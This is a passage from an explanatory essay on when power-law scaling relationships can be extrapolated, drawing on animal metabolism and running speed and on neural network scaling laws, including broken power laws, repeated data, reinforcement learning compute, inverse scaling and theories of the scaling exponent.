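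The formula fits well, with an R² of 0.89, and better than polynomials did. The proposed explanation is that sprinting relies on energy stored in fast-twitch muscle, and large animals exhaust this store before they reach full speed. However, the team's own estimates do not produce the fitted curve. From published muscle measurements, they expected the time needed to accelerate to grow as mass to a power between 0.06 and 0.25, and the time available to grow as mass to a power between 0.76 and 1.27. Large animals would then have more than enough time. Those ranges imply that i lies between about 0.5 and 1.2, which gives no peak. The formula therefore describes the reversal well but is weak evidence for this cause.

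Other researchers have proposed different causes. *Why are the fastest runners of intermediate size?* compares the mechanical demands of running with what muscles can supply. It also mentions that very large animals may have little need to flee predators, and that they include so few species that none may have specialised in speed. *Dynamic similarity and the peculiar allometry of maximum running speed* models muscle as a motor with limits on how much work it can do and how fast it can shorten. Travel speed, which animals sustain over long distances, also peaks at intermediate sizes, and *The travel speeds of large animals are limited by their heat-dissipation capacities* attributes this to the risk of overheating. Reliable measurements of top speed are scarce, but the decline in top speed among the largest animals is much better established than any explanation of it.

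### What data from one group could reveal

There are usually signs before a reversal like the one in running speed, because a smooth curve has to flatten before it turns down. *The evolutionary biomechanics of locomotor function in giant land animals* notes that much research on how gait changes with size covers only animals from mice to horses, and that the patterns found there tend to break down in larger animals. Even within that range, cheetahs are faster than horses and weigh far less, so someone with no data on larger animals could already have doubted that speed keeps rising with mass as a power law.

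There is no such warning when another group follows a separate line. Measurements of mammals can fall on a perfectly straight line and still contain no information about the level for reptiles or the exponent for jellyfish. Measuring more mammals would narrow the confidence interval around the mammalian exponent but would not make it more relevant to other animals.

An observer with data only from mammals could still have looked for differences between subgroups. If perching birds and other birds have different metabolic rates at the same mass, we should expect larger differences between birds and reptiles. The observer could also have listed what every member of the sample has in common. All mammals are warm-blooded and pump blood through closed vessels, and either feature could affect the exponent or the level. The observer could not tell from the list which features matter, as the planarians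 show, but extrapolation is riskiest for organisms that lack the features on it.

Extended to a bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram, Kleiber's law predicts a resting metabolic rate of about 19 watts per gram. Ilker and colleagues estimate that an organism could use at most 33 watts per gram if all its ATP-consuming enzymes worked as fast as the fastest known motor protein, which they consider unrealistic. A resting cell is implausible at more than half that maximum, so the mammalian trend must fail somewhere between mammals and bacteria. Bacteria are close to the average for all organisms, about 0.004 watts per gram, which is nearly 5,000 times lower than the prediction. The bacterial rates are for 25°C, but the difference from a mammal's body temperature explains only a factor of two or three.

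This calculation shows that a break or bend must exist, but not where it is. Locating it requires measuring organisms outside the group, and a few can be enough to reveal a large difference in level. Estimating an exponent takes more work, because the new sample must itself cover a wide range of sizes.

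## Breaks in neural scaling

Bacteria, protists and animals follow different scaling lines, and neural networks can also shift from one line to another. Some breaks occur while the method stays the same, for example when developers run out of fresh training data. Others occur because developers adopt a new method with its own scaling curve.

### A formula with breaks

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly:

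y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ [1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

Here y is a measure of performance such as loss or error rate, and x is a measure of scale such as compute or the amount of data. The product ∏ has one factor for each break. With no breaks, the formula is a power law plus a floor: a is the floor, b sets the level, and −c₀ is the exponent. Each break adds three parameters:

- dᵢ is the scale at which the break occurs.
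- cᵢ is the change in steepness. A positive value makes the curve fall faster, and a negative one makes it flatten or even turn upwards.
- fᵢ is the width of the break. The smaller it is, the sharper the break.

A curve with one break therefore has six constants to fit, and a curve with two has nine.

The width of a break determines how much warning there is before it. If we ignore the floor, the local exponent of a curve with one break is −(c₀ + c₁·u/(1+u)), where u = (x/d)^(1/f). The table gives the exponent's magnitude for an invented curve that steepens from 0.1 to 0.3.

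| Scale | Smooth break (f = 1) | Sharp break (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| d/100 | 0.102 | 0.100 |
| d/10 | 0.118 | 0.100 |
| d/2 | 0.167 | 0.100 |
| d | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 2d | 0.233 | 0.300 |
| 10d | 0.282 | 0.300 |

Precise measurements could reveal the smooth break at a tenth of its scale. The sharp one is practically invisible even at half its scale.

With enough breaks, the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit is little evidence for it. Caballero's team therefore compared the formula's predictions for held-out points, mostly at larger scales, with those of four simpler formulas. It was the most accurate in 69 per cent of 72 image-classification cases and 75 per cent of 20 language cases, while the runner-up was best in 14 and 10 per cent respectively. Unlike the simpler formulas, it can also describe reversals such as double descent, in which error rises for a while as scale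 increases and then falls again.

### How close the data must come to a break

In the conference version of the paper, Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested how early a break becomes predictable by training networks to add four-digit numbers. The error starts to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. They averaged more than 1,000 runs at each data size, but could predict the rest of the curve only when they included data sizes up to at least 720 examples, well past the break. When they simulated the curve without noise, as if they had infinitely many runs, they still needed points up to about 415 examples.

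They concluded that nobody can currently extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data. They also found that points from before an earlier sharp break are often useless for prediction, which is a reason to leave very small models out of a scaling ladder.

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extended the formula to several inputs that vary at once, such as model size, data, training steps and learning rate. The extended formula has separate terms for the limit that each input sets, for overfitting and for badly chosen training settings. It extrapolated best in 14 of 23 vision comparisons and eight of nine language comparisons. On loss data from the Chinchilla study, its typical error was about 0.4 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for a refitted Chinchilla formula.

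The comparison included three simplified versions that can match the same range of curves if they have enough breaks. They usually extrapolated less well, so the full version's advantage comes from sensible restrictions on the curve's shape rather than from flexibility. In the Pythia tests, the most flexible formula also extrapolated badly.

The hardest test was sparse parity. A network sees 40 binary digits and has to learn whether the number of ones among four of them is odd, without being told which four matter. For the first few hundred training steps, it makes no visible progress. The unified law still extrapolated the results accurately, using averages of more than 100 runs per point. A noise-free simulation showed that, as with addition, the law could predict results beyond a break only if the fitted points came close to it.

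Having several inputs may make this easier. With two inputs, such as model size and training time, a break is a line on a plot of one against the other. Low-compute runs might come close to some part of that line even if none approaches the scale of the planned run.

### Identifying a break from seven points

In *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026) trained networks to predict how metals respond to light from their crystal structure. They first calculated the responses of 201,361 materials, which took about 2.3 million processor hours. They then trained networks of three designs on seven subsets of the data, each twice the size of the last, from 2,500 to 160,000 materials.

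For each design, they fitted four formulas to the seven average losses: a power law, a power law with a floor, and a broken power law with and without an adjustable level. They chose among the formulas using AICc, which penalises extra parameters severely when there are only seven points. Under the usual formula for least-squares fits, a third parameter improves the score only if it cuts the mean squared error by a factor of about 2.7, and a fourth must cut it by a further factor of about 7.

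The broken power law without an adjustable level performed best for all three designs. Its exponent rises from 0.15–0.18 to 0.38–0.42, with the change centred on 27,000 to 52,000 materials. Extrapolating from small data sets would therefore have overestimated the loss. For one design, the published constants imply that a power law fitted to the three smallest subsets would overestimate the loss at 160,000 materials by about 30 per cent. Großmann and colleagues suggest that a network learns only broad trends from small data sets but can learn finer detail from larger ones.

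The evidence that the curve steepens is stronger than the evidence for where it steepens. The formula has no adjustable level, so its two power laws must meet where the loss is exactly 1. The loss is the sum of two errors, one of which is in units of frequency or energy, so changing the unit would move the fitted break. MacKay objected to a similar dependence on units in the quadratic for mammals. The formula also fixes the width of the break. It spreads most of the change over a hundredfold range of data, wider than the 64-fold range tested, which makes the change closer to gradual curvature than to a break. Even at 160,000 materials, the fitted local exponent is only about 0.35, so the exponent's upper values are extrapolations.

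The researchers also fitted separate power laws to the first three and last three points for one design. The slopes clearly differ and do not depend on the unit. But each run made 500 passes through its data in batches of 256, so the networks received about 5,000 updates on the smallest subset and more than 300,000 on the largest. This longer training may account for part of the steepening.

### Loss floors and models that are too small

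Großmann's team also varied network size from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters while keeping the data at 20,000 materials. Loss fell as a power law up to about five million parameters, with exponents of 0.41 to 0.58, and then levelled off. The power law with a floor had the best AICc. Extrapolating a pure power law from the smaller networks would have overestimated the gains from the larger ones.

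This floor is probably not irreducible loss. The networks were predicting calculated values, which in principle contain no randomness, and a joint fit to model size and data size needed no floor. Larger networks also gained more when they had more data. A floor measured by varying only one input can therefore reflect a limit set by another.

The shape of the scaling curve depended on the size of the network. In the smallest networks, loss fell as a power law at first but began to level off at around 40,000 materials, because the networks had too little capacity to use more data. With about one million parameters, a single power law described the whole range, and in much larger networks the curve steepened.

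A model can also be too small for the length of its input. In *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) trained language models to predict which film a person would watch next. Adding each film's genre made the input about 30 per cent longer. A model with eight billion parameters still followed a power law closely, with an R² of 0.997, but a model with half a billion parameters no longer did, and its predictions were worse than without the genres. The researchers suspect that the smaller model lacked the capacity to use the longer input, though they did not test this. *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reports a related pattern in forecasting models, where larger models can use a longer history before the benefit levels off.

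### Repeated data

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new. Developers who run out of fresh text have to repeat what they have, and repetition eventually causes overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training examples that do not help with new text. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, describe two earlier attempts to allow for this. A 2023 law by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues gave repeated tokens less value than fresh ones, but implied that more repetition always helps. In 2026 Justin Lovelace and colleagues added a penalty for overfitting:

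L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·R)^β + P·(R − 1)^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes through them. The last term is a penalty that grows with more passes and larger models, and shrinks with more unique tokens. With a single pass, the penalty is zero and the formula reduces to Chinchilla's.

Baron's team applied this law to a data set of 100 million tokens, using the earlier training recipe. The predicted loss reached its minimum at 10^18 to 10^19 operations, then rose with more compute. A developer could stop adding compute at that point, so in practice progress would stall rather than reverse. Earlier researchers had missed the problem because they had studied only small budgets, where loss was still falling.

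The stall depended on the recipe, which kept the same training settings at every scale. One of these was weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and limits overfitting. Baron's team found that the best weight decay rises about sixfold when the number of passes rises 16-fold. They also used ensembling, training several models separately and averaging their predictions. At 10^19 operations, the new recipe lowered the loss from 3.35 to 3.27. At 10^20 operations, the loss was below 3.20, and it kept falling as compute grew. The team checked its prescriptions at budgets up to 12 times larger than those used for fitting.

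Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, proposed a different formula for limited data:

L = E + (L₀ − E)·h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c·N^γ/D^δ

D counts unique examples and T counts all examples seen, including repeats. The three parts of h represent a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. L₀ is the upper limit on the loss, which is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it is ln 32,000, or about 10.4. The Chinchilla formula has no upper limit, so its loss becomes infinite as the amount of data approaches zero. Because the overfitting term grows with N, any fixed data set has a best model size. In an experiment on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, that size was about 250,000 parameters.

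This formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 held-out tests against competitors that included refitted versions of the Chinchilla formula and the broken power law. However, Baron's team generally found that Lovelace's formula fitted their own observations best. Bryant and Liu state that each fit holds only for one type of architecture, one data distribution and one training recipe.

### Reinforcement learning

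A forecast based on a scaling law can be wrong because the law fails for a fixed method or because people replace the method. The power law for small materials data sets would fail in the first way, giving wrong predictions for the same networks trained by the same procedure. For repeated text, a forecast of stalled progress could have been accurate for the old method but wrong about what developers would achieve, because they changed the method. Larger runs with an old method can show that its scaling law fails, but they provide no information about untried methods.

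Reinforcement learning is the largest recent change in how language models are trained. After a model has learned to predict text, it attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. The Chinchilla formula has no term for the compute used in this stage. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) for it, or 3.75 per cent of the model's earlier training compute, and that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 models.

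Khatri's team fitted this curve to the share of held-out mathematics problems that a model solves:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / [1 + (C_mid/C)^B]

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets the steepness. The curve is a broken power law with a single break. Well below C_mid, the gain grows as C^B. Well above it, the gain is almost constant, and the gap between the score and the ceiling shrinks as C^−B. With B near 2, as in the team's final recipe, doubling the compute then cuts the gap to about a quarter.

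They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an eight-billion-parameter model's training run, leaving out the earliest part, and used it to predict the score up to 100,000. The measured scores followed the prediction closely. A similar test on a larger model, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, also succeeded. These are good held-out tests, but they extend the curve only two- or threefold. The estimated ceiling also varied by about 0.02 between repeated runs.

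Each reinforcement learning method has its own ceiling. In one experiment, computing the network's last layer with greater numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling, so a short experiment would have wrongly favoured smaller batches. Chen and colleagues found similar crossovers in film recommendation. Adding genres made one language model worse when it had little training data and better when it had more, although the versions with and without genres each followed their own power law.

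Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the saturating curve against a log-linear law, R = R₀ + B·log(C/C_ref), which has no ceiling and adds the same number of points with every doubling of compute. They trained one base model on mathematics alone and, separately, on mathematics and code. Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps with an average R² above 0.99, and their curves were often nearly indistinguishable.

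The researchers then continued both runs to step 350, almost doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the mixed run levelled off, following the saturating curve. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. Even a twofold extrapolation therefore depended on which formula was used, and the better formula differed between two runs that started from the same model.

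### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Developers can also use more compute when running a model, by letting it reason for longer or try a problem several times. The training loss doesn't capture the effect of either. Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on a model's output during reinforcement learning from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens. Scores rose more slowly at first, but the fitted ceiling was higher. A curve fitted early in the run correctly predicted the later scores.

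The success rate over repeated attempts follows a different curve. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, at least one of N independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Pass@N is the average of this probability over a set of problems. On a reasoning task called BoxNet, Cheng's team found that a model solved 3.8 per cent of problems in one attempt and 34.0 per cent within 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the figures were 9.9 and 51.0 per cent.

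If the model had a 3.8 per cent chance of solving every problem on each attempt, 1,024 attempts would have solved practically all of them. It must have had almost no chance on many problems and a much better chance on others. The average score for one attempt is therefore not enough to predict the rest of the curve, which depends on how the chances are spread across problems.

On many tests, especially in mathematics, reinforcement learning raised the model's score with one attempt but lowered its score with 1,024 attempts. The model's curves before and after training therefore cross, and the better version depends on how many attempts the user can run. Pass@N counts a problem as solved if any of the N attempts is correct, but a correct attempt helps the user only if there is some way to recognise it.

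### Tasks on which larger models did worse

On some tasks, larger models have performed worse than smaller ones, a pattern called inverse scaling. For *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find examples and collected 11 data sets. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) describes these tasks as mainly involving memorised patterns, distractors and spurious correlations. The larger models still had lower training loss, so a scaling law for loss did not predict their worse performance on these tasks.

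Some of these trends reversed again in larger models. The contest's organisers had tested models with up to 280 billion parameters. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested models with up to 540 billion, trained with five times as much compute, and found that only four of the 11 tasks still showed inverse scaling. On average, performance fell and then rose as models grew.

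Wei and colleagues explain the U-shaped curve by supposing that such a task contains an easier distractor task. On this account, a small model can do neither task, a medium-sized one gets more answers wrong because it does the distractor task instead, and a large one can ignore the distractor and do the real task. McKenzie's team also acknowledged trends that rise and then fall, and concluded that scaling trends predict the behavior of larger models less reliably than people had thought.

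Models that handle both images and text still show inverse scaling in a minority of comparisons. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examines 375 cases in which a smaller model had beaten a larger one. The researchers retested both models, asking them to reason step by step before answering. The smaller model kept a clear lead in 96 cases, and the order reversed in 101. Some of the larger models' improvement may be an effect of selection, since cases chosen for an unusual result tend to look less unusual when tested again. But the larger models also recovered 43.5 per cent of the questions they had lost, without any further training.

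## Whether a theory of the exponent justifies extending it

Data from inside a fitted range cannot rule out a break beyond it, but a theory that explains the law might. A pendulum's period grows as the square root of its length. Mechanics shows that this holds whenever the swing is small and the pendulum is short compared with the radius of the Earth. A physicist can therefore apply the law to lengths that nobody has tried and say where it will fail.

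The argument for extending a power law, whether for metabolism or neural network loss, is that if a known mechanism produces the law, the law should hold wherever that mechanism operates. This argument is sound only if three conditions are met. The mechanism must imply the observed exponent at the sizes in question. It must be the actual cause, since several mechanisms could produce nearly the same line on a log-log plot. And it must keep operating in the same way beyond the range of the data.

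### Three-quarters from a network of vessels

In 1997 Geoffrey West, James Brown and Brian Enquist derived the three-quarters exponent from the way blood vessels branch. Savage, Deeds and Fontana (2008), in *Sizing Up Allometric Scaling Theory*, set out the model's eight assumptions and the full derivation. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. Every vessel splits into n smaller ones, from the aorta down to the capillaries. After K splits there are n^K capillaries.
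2. Capillaries are the same size in a shrew and a whale, and each delivers the same flow. Metabolic rate B is therefore proportional to the number of capillaries.
3. The network fills the body, so the vessels at each level together serve the body's whole volume. Each vessel serves a volume proportional to the cube of its length. Vessels must therefore shorten by a factor of n^(1/3) at each split.
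4. Evolution has minimised the energy needed to pump blood. In large vessels, the pulse from the heart partly reflects at a junction unless the branches have the same total cross-sectional area as the parent vessel. Each branch therefore has 1/n of its parent's area.
5. The blood at one level equals the number of vessels times their area times their length. At each split, these change by factors of n, 1/n and n^(−1/3). Each level therefore holds n^(1/3) times as much blood as the next one down.
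6. Adding up the levels from the capillaries to the aorta gives a geometric sum. Total blood volume is proportional to B·(1 + n^(1/3) + n^(2/3) + … + n^(K/3)). In a very large network, this sum is proportional to its last term, which is the cube root of the number of capillaries. Blood volume therefore grows as B·B^(1/3), or B^(4/3).
7. Blood volume is proportional to body mass M, so M grows as B^(4/3) and B grows as M^(3/4).

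If each vessel splits in two, adding one more level of branching doubles the number of capillaries and multiplies the blood volume by about 2.5. An animal about 2.5 times as heavy uses only twice as much energy because a larger share of its blood is in big vessels.

### The correction for finite size

The sixth step is exact only for an infinitely large animal. It also ignores the smallest vessels, where friction wastes more energy than reflected pulses do. To minimise friction, total cross-sectional area must increase at each split, which also slows the blood down. In this part of the network, every level holds the same amount of blood. West and his co-authors calculated that it consists of the 24 levels nearest the capillaries in every mammal, if vessels split in two. Including both parts gives

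M = c₀·B + c₁·B^(4/3)

where both constants are positive. The first term matters most in small animals and the second in large ones. The local exponent therefore starts near 1 and falls towards three-quarters as size increases, without ever going below it.

Savage and colleagues built artificial networks covering eight orders of magnitude in blood volume, roughly the range from shrews to whales, and fitted a straight line to them. The slope was 0.81, outside the confidence intervals of the exponents measured for mammals. The direction of the curvature is a more serious problem. The table compares local exponents calculated from the model, assuming the smallest mammal weighs one gram, with those from the quadratic fit to 636 species.

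| Body mass | Network model | Quadratic fit to data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| 1 kg | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| 100 kg | 0.77 | 0.86 |

The model predicts that the exponent falls with body size, but the measured exponent rises. The model therefore gives no support for extending Kleiber's line to small mammals, since it predicts an exponent of three-quarters only for the very largest. It also predicts a heart-rate exponent of about −0.27 that changes little with size. In a data set of only 26 heart rates, however, the exponent was −0.33 for the smallest three orders of magnitude in mass and −0.25 for the smallest six.

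One defence is that basal metabolism is the wrong test, because animals spend little of their lives completely at rest. Clarke compared the two predicted exponents, 0.75 and 0.81, with measured ones. For mammals above 150 grams, the basal exponent was compatible only with 0.75, and the field exponent, measured in animals living in the wild, only with 0.81. This favours the corrected model. But the field exponents for birds and reptiles match neither value, and field rates in mammals curve in the same direction as basal rates, so the curvature problem remains.

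### Repairing the network model

A network made only of pulse-carrying vessels would produce curvature in the right direction, because c₀ is then negative. But blood in such a network would reach the capillaries without slowing down first, unlike blood in real animals. Savage and colleagues also let small vessels split into three, four or five branches while large ones split into two. This lowered the fitted exponent, but never to three-quarters.

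Kolokotrones and colleagues had more success by moving the boundary between the two kinds of vessel. When they placed it a fixed number of levels from the heart instead of from the capillaries, the model curved in the right direction but fitted almost as badly as the original. When they placed it a fixed fraction of the way down the network, the model fitted nearly as well as the quadratic. They chose these changes after seeing the curvature, and wrote that a more detailed energy calculation should help determine whether the changes are physically realistic. Until someone does that calculation, the good fit shows only that a network model can produce the observed curve, not that blood vessels cause it.

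The theory's prediction for small mammals also changed. Clarke points out that the 1997 paper predicted steeper scaling in small mammals, whereas papers by West and Brown in 2004 and 2005 predicted an exponent below three-quarters. West and Brown had reconsidered blood flow and concluded that small mammals lose more energy in their vessels. The new version matches the data and may well be better physics. But anyone who used the theory in 1997 to correct Kleiber's line for small mammals would have moved the exponent in the wrong direction.

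The model also assumes that blood flow determines metabolic rate. Clarke describes an argument for this by the physiologist Roland Coulson and colleagues. Comparable cells in a small reptile and a very large mammal can differ in metabolic rate by several orders of magnitude, too much for differences in enzymes or nutrients to explain. Blood also gives up about the same fraction of its oxygen on each circuit, so the speed of delivery must differ. This shows that supply and use vary together, but not which one determines the other. If large animals needed less energy per gram for some other reason, evolution could have given them fewer capillaries per gram to match.

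### Rival explanations of metabolic scaling

Ballesteros and colleagues derive their sum of two terms without any vessels. They start from two imaginary extremes. An animal that turned all its energy into heat would follow the surface law, so its metabolic rate would grow as M^(2/3). An animal that turned all its energy into useful work would face no limit from its surface, and its rate would grow in proportion to M. Real animals lie in between. If f is the fraction of energy that goes into useful work,

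B = f·k·M + (1 − f)·k′·M^(2/3)

where k and k′ are constants. With the values fitted to mammals, the two terms are equal at about 120 kilograms. The surface term makes up about 95 per cent of the total for a 20-gram mouse, and would make up about 10 per cent for a 100-tonne whale. When the researchers let both exponents vary, the best fit returned 1 and two-thirds to within half a per cent.

That result is impressive for mammals, but the formula works less well for other groups. For insects, a single power law fits better, and for plants the researchers replaced the exponent of two-thirds with three-quarters. For flying birds, the proportional term nearly vanishes and the formula fits no better than a single power law.

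The theory of heat and work and the repaired network model both fit the measured mammals well, but they predict different exponents for larger ones. The exponent levels off at a constant value in any version of the network model, but keeps rising towards 1 in the theory of heat and work. Extrapolating to the largest whales therefore requires knowing which mechanism applies, and the existing measurements are not enough to determine that.

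*An Integrated Perspective on the Causes of Hypometric Metabolic Scaling in Animals* (Harrison, Biewener and colleagues, 2022) lists 11 possible evolutionary reasons why larger animals use less energy per gram. Some concern geometry, such as the relative weakness of large bones, and others concern natural selection, such as harmful mutations accumulating in the small populations typical of large species. The paper separates these evolutionary reasons from the bodily mechanisms that reduce energy use, which biologists understand better. Large mammals have relatively small brains, livers and kidneys, which are organs that use a lot of energy. Their cell membranes also leak ions more slowly, so cells use less energy pumping the ions back.

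Ant colonies are hard to fit into any single explanation of metabolic scaling. Larger colonies use less energy per gram of ant, even though no vessels connect the ants, and laboratory colonies can have as much food and air as they need. Either metabolic scaling has several causes, or its one cause is more general than blood vessels or body surfaces. If it has several, their relative influence could change with size, and so could the exponent.

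### Exponents from the dimension of the data

Theories of neural scaling have a similar problem. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports at least three explanations for the kind of scaling law that matters most in practice, and describes its causes as poorly understood.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) gives one of the earliest theories of the exponent. Images and texts have thousands of components, but those components do not vary independently. A network might represent the data using far fewer numbers, say d of them, so that each example is a point in a d-dimensional space. The network then has to approximate a smooth function over that space.

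Suppose it does so by dividing the space into small cubes with sides of length s and using a separate linear approximation in each. The number of cubes, and so roughly the number of parameters N, is s^(−d). The error of a linear approximation shrinks as s², and the loss, which depends on the squared error, shrinks as s⁴. Since s = N^(−1/d), the loss falls as

L ∝ N^(−4/d)

If d is 2, halving s takes four times as many parameters and cuts the loss 16-fold. If d is 50, the same improvement takes 2^50, or about 10^15, times as many parameters, and the exponent is only 0.08. A large d would explain why language models improve so slowly with size, and why the law holds over so many orders of magnitude. Even a huge increase in parameters changes the resolution only slightly, so there is little opportunity for new behavior to appear.

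Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training networks to imitate randomly generated networks with between 2 and 19 inputs. They measured d separately, from the distances between neighbouring points in the trained networks' internal representations, and found that it was close to 4 divided by the exponent. The formula also held for a simple image classifier, but not for a language model, whose exponent of 0.076 implies a d of about 53 when the measured value was at least 90. This is consistent with the theory, because 4/d is strictly a lower bound on the exponent, which a function with a simple structure can exceed. But the formula would have given a poor forecast. With d at 90, a tenfold increase in parameters should cut the loss by 10 per cent, and the actual figure is 16 per cent.

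*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to data and described a second regime. The exponent depends on d when either model size or data is effectively unlimited and the other is growing. But if the model is small and fixed while the data grow, more data only average out sampling noise, and the loss approaches that model's floor with an exponent of 1, whatever the data are like. Experiments on several architectures and data sets confirmed the exponent of 1. The link between the exponent and d was close for artificial data but "less clear" for standard image collections.

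The theory allows for several ways in which the power law could end:

- The data run out and the network overfits.
- The loss reaches the level set by randomness in the data.
- The network exhausts the coarse structure of the data. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that the data might be shaped like a pancake, with extra dimensions so thin that only very large models can make use of them. The effective d would then rise and the exponent would fall.

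They found a hint that d depends on scale, since it was only about 7 when measured within a single passage of 1,024 tokens. The scaling law could break where a new dimension starts to matter, but the theory gives no way to calculate that point from small models.

Another version of the theory describes the data as a list of features, ranked from most to least important. According to *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), scaling laws exist because this list has no natural cutoff, so there is always another feature worth learning. If real data do have a cutoff, the law should end when models reach it.

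In simple enough models, theory can locate a break exactly. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, analyses a network in which only the last layer is trained. While there are fewer training examples than features, the error falls with an exponent set by the data. The error peaks when the two numbers are about equal, then falls with an exponent of 1. Someone who knew the number of features could predict this break without having seen it. In the same model, more training examples make the failure rate fall faster over repeated attempts at a problem, but only up to a limit set by how many problems are intrinsically hard.

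Researchers have also used the theory in reverse, to infer the dimension of the data from a measured exponent. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports exponents of about 1 for model size and 0.54 for data in a family of chemistry models. By the formula of Bahri and colleagues, the data exponent implies that the data have about seven dimensions, and the researchers conclude that better data would help more than larger models. This applies the theory without testing it. Sharma and Kaplan point out that the theory is circular unless someone measures the dimension independently.

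### Skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) instead suppose, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, that predicting text requires many separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. In their model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used quanta first. The probability that a prediction needs the k-th quantum is proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

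If a network has learned the first n quanta, its excess loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the quanta it has not learned. Summing k^(−(α+1)) from k = n + 1 onwards gives approximately n^(−α)/α, so the excess loss falls as n^(−α). If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the exponent for parameters is also α. For data, suppose a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a quantum. With D examples, it can learn the quanta whose frequency exceeds some constant divided by D. Their number grows as D^(1/(α+1)), so the exponent for data is α/(α+1).

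On this account, a smooth curve is the average of many sudden steps. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task from 500 separate puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned each puzzle abruptly, while the average loss fell smoothly with roughly the predicted exponents. In language models, however, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several, as if each prediction drew on many quanta. The researchers also measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 in the Pythia models, but only after leaving out the largest of the seven, which did not fit the line. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) gives the theory some support by reporting breakthroughs on groups of examples that were not visible in the average loss.

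The relation between the two exponents is a sharper test, because the theory requires the data exponent to be smaller than the parameter exponent. In the refitted Chinchilla constants it is slightly larger, at 0.366 against 0.348, whereas the theory would predict 0.258. With ten times as much data, the part of the loss due to limited data would fall by 57 per cent under the fitted exponent and by 45 per cent under the predicted one. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for training steps, whose exponent the theory usually underestimates. It proposes a "domino" model, in which learning one skill clears the way for the next and the exponents for parameters and steps are equal. Neither model works when skill frequencies fall exactly as 1/k, because both then predict no improvement with scale.

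*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) questions the theory's assumption that skills contribute independently, since some skills probably build on others. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) adds the possibility that an architecture cannot express some skills, and shows that a more expressive architecture can scale better in this idealised setting. If so, an exponent measured on one architecture need not apply to another.

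The power law would end if the frequencies of the quanta stopped following a power law, or if the supply of rare examples ran out. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the theory to explain why repeated passes over the same text bring diminishing returns, because they add no new rare skills. The list of quanta could also be finite. If it stops at the K-th quantum, the excess loss is proportional to n^(−α) − K^(−α), which is a power law minus a constant. Fitting a power law with an adjustable floor would give a nearly perfect fit and the correct exponent, but a floor that was too low. The loss would follow the prediction until the network learned the last quantum, then abruptly stop falling. Even with a correct theory of the exponent, we could therefore not tell how far the law extends, because K does not affect the shape of the curve before that point.

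These two accounts are not the only possible ones. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) offers an explanation that doesn't require the frequencies of skills to follow a power law. In its model, training has to overcome barriers of different heights, and if those heights follow an exponential distribution, the waiting times follow a power law. Other researchers have observed power-law scaling on artificial data with no explicit power-law structure. As with mammals, we can infer little about the cause of a power law from its existence.

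### An exponent predicted from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) ran the best test so far in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They predicted the data exponent from two properties of the text, without fitting anything to the curve they wanted to explain.

The first property is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with distance. If the tokens are n places apart, the correlation between them falls as n^(−β), where β is a property of the text and unrelated to the Chinchilla constant. In a sample of D tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about D^(−1/2). A model can therefore learn only from connections stronger than that, which means looking back no further than about D^(1/(2β)) tokens. The second property is how much a longer context helps. With n previous tokens to go on, the avoidable uncertainty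 about the next one falls as n^(−γ). Combining the two gives

excess loss ∝ D^(−γ/(2β))

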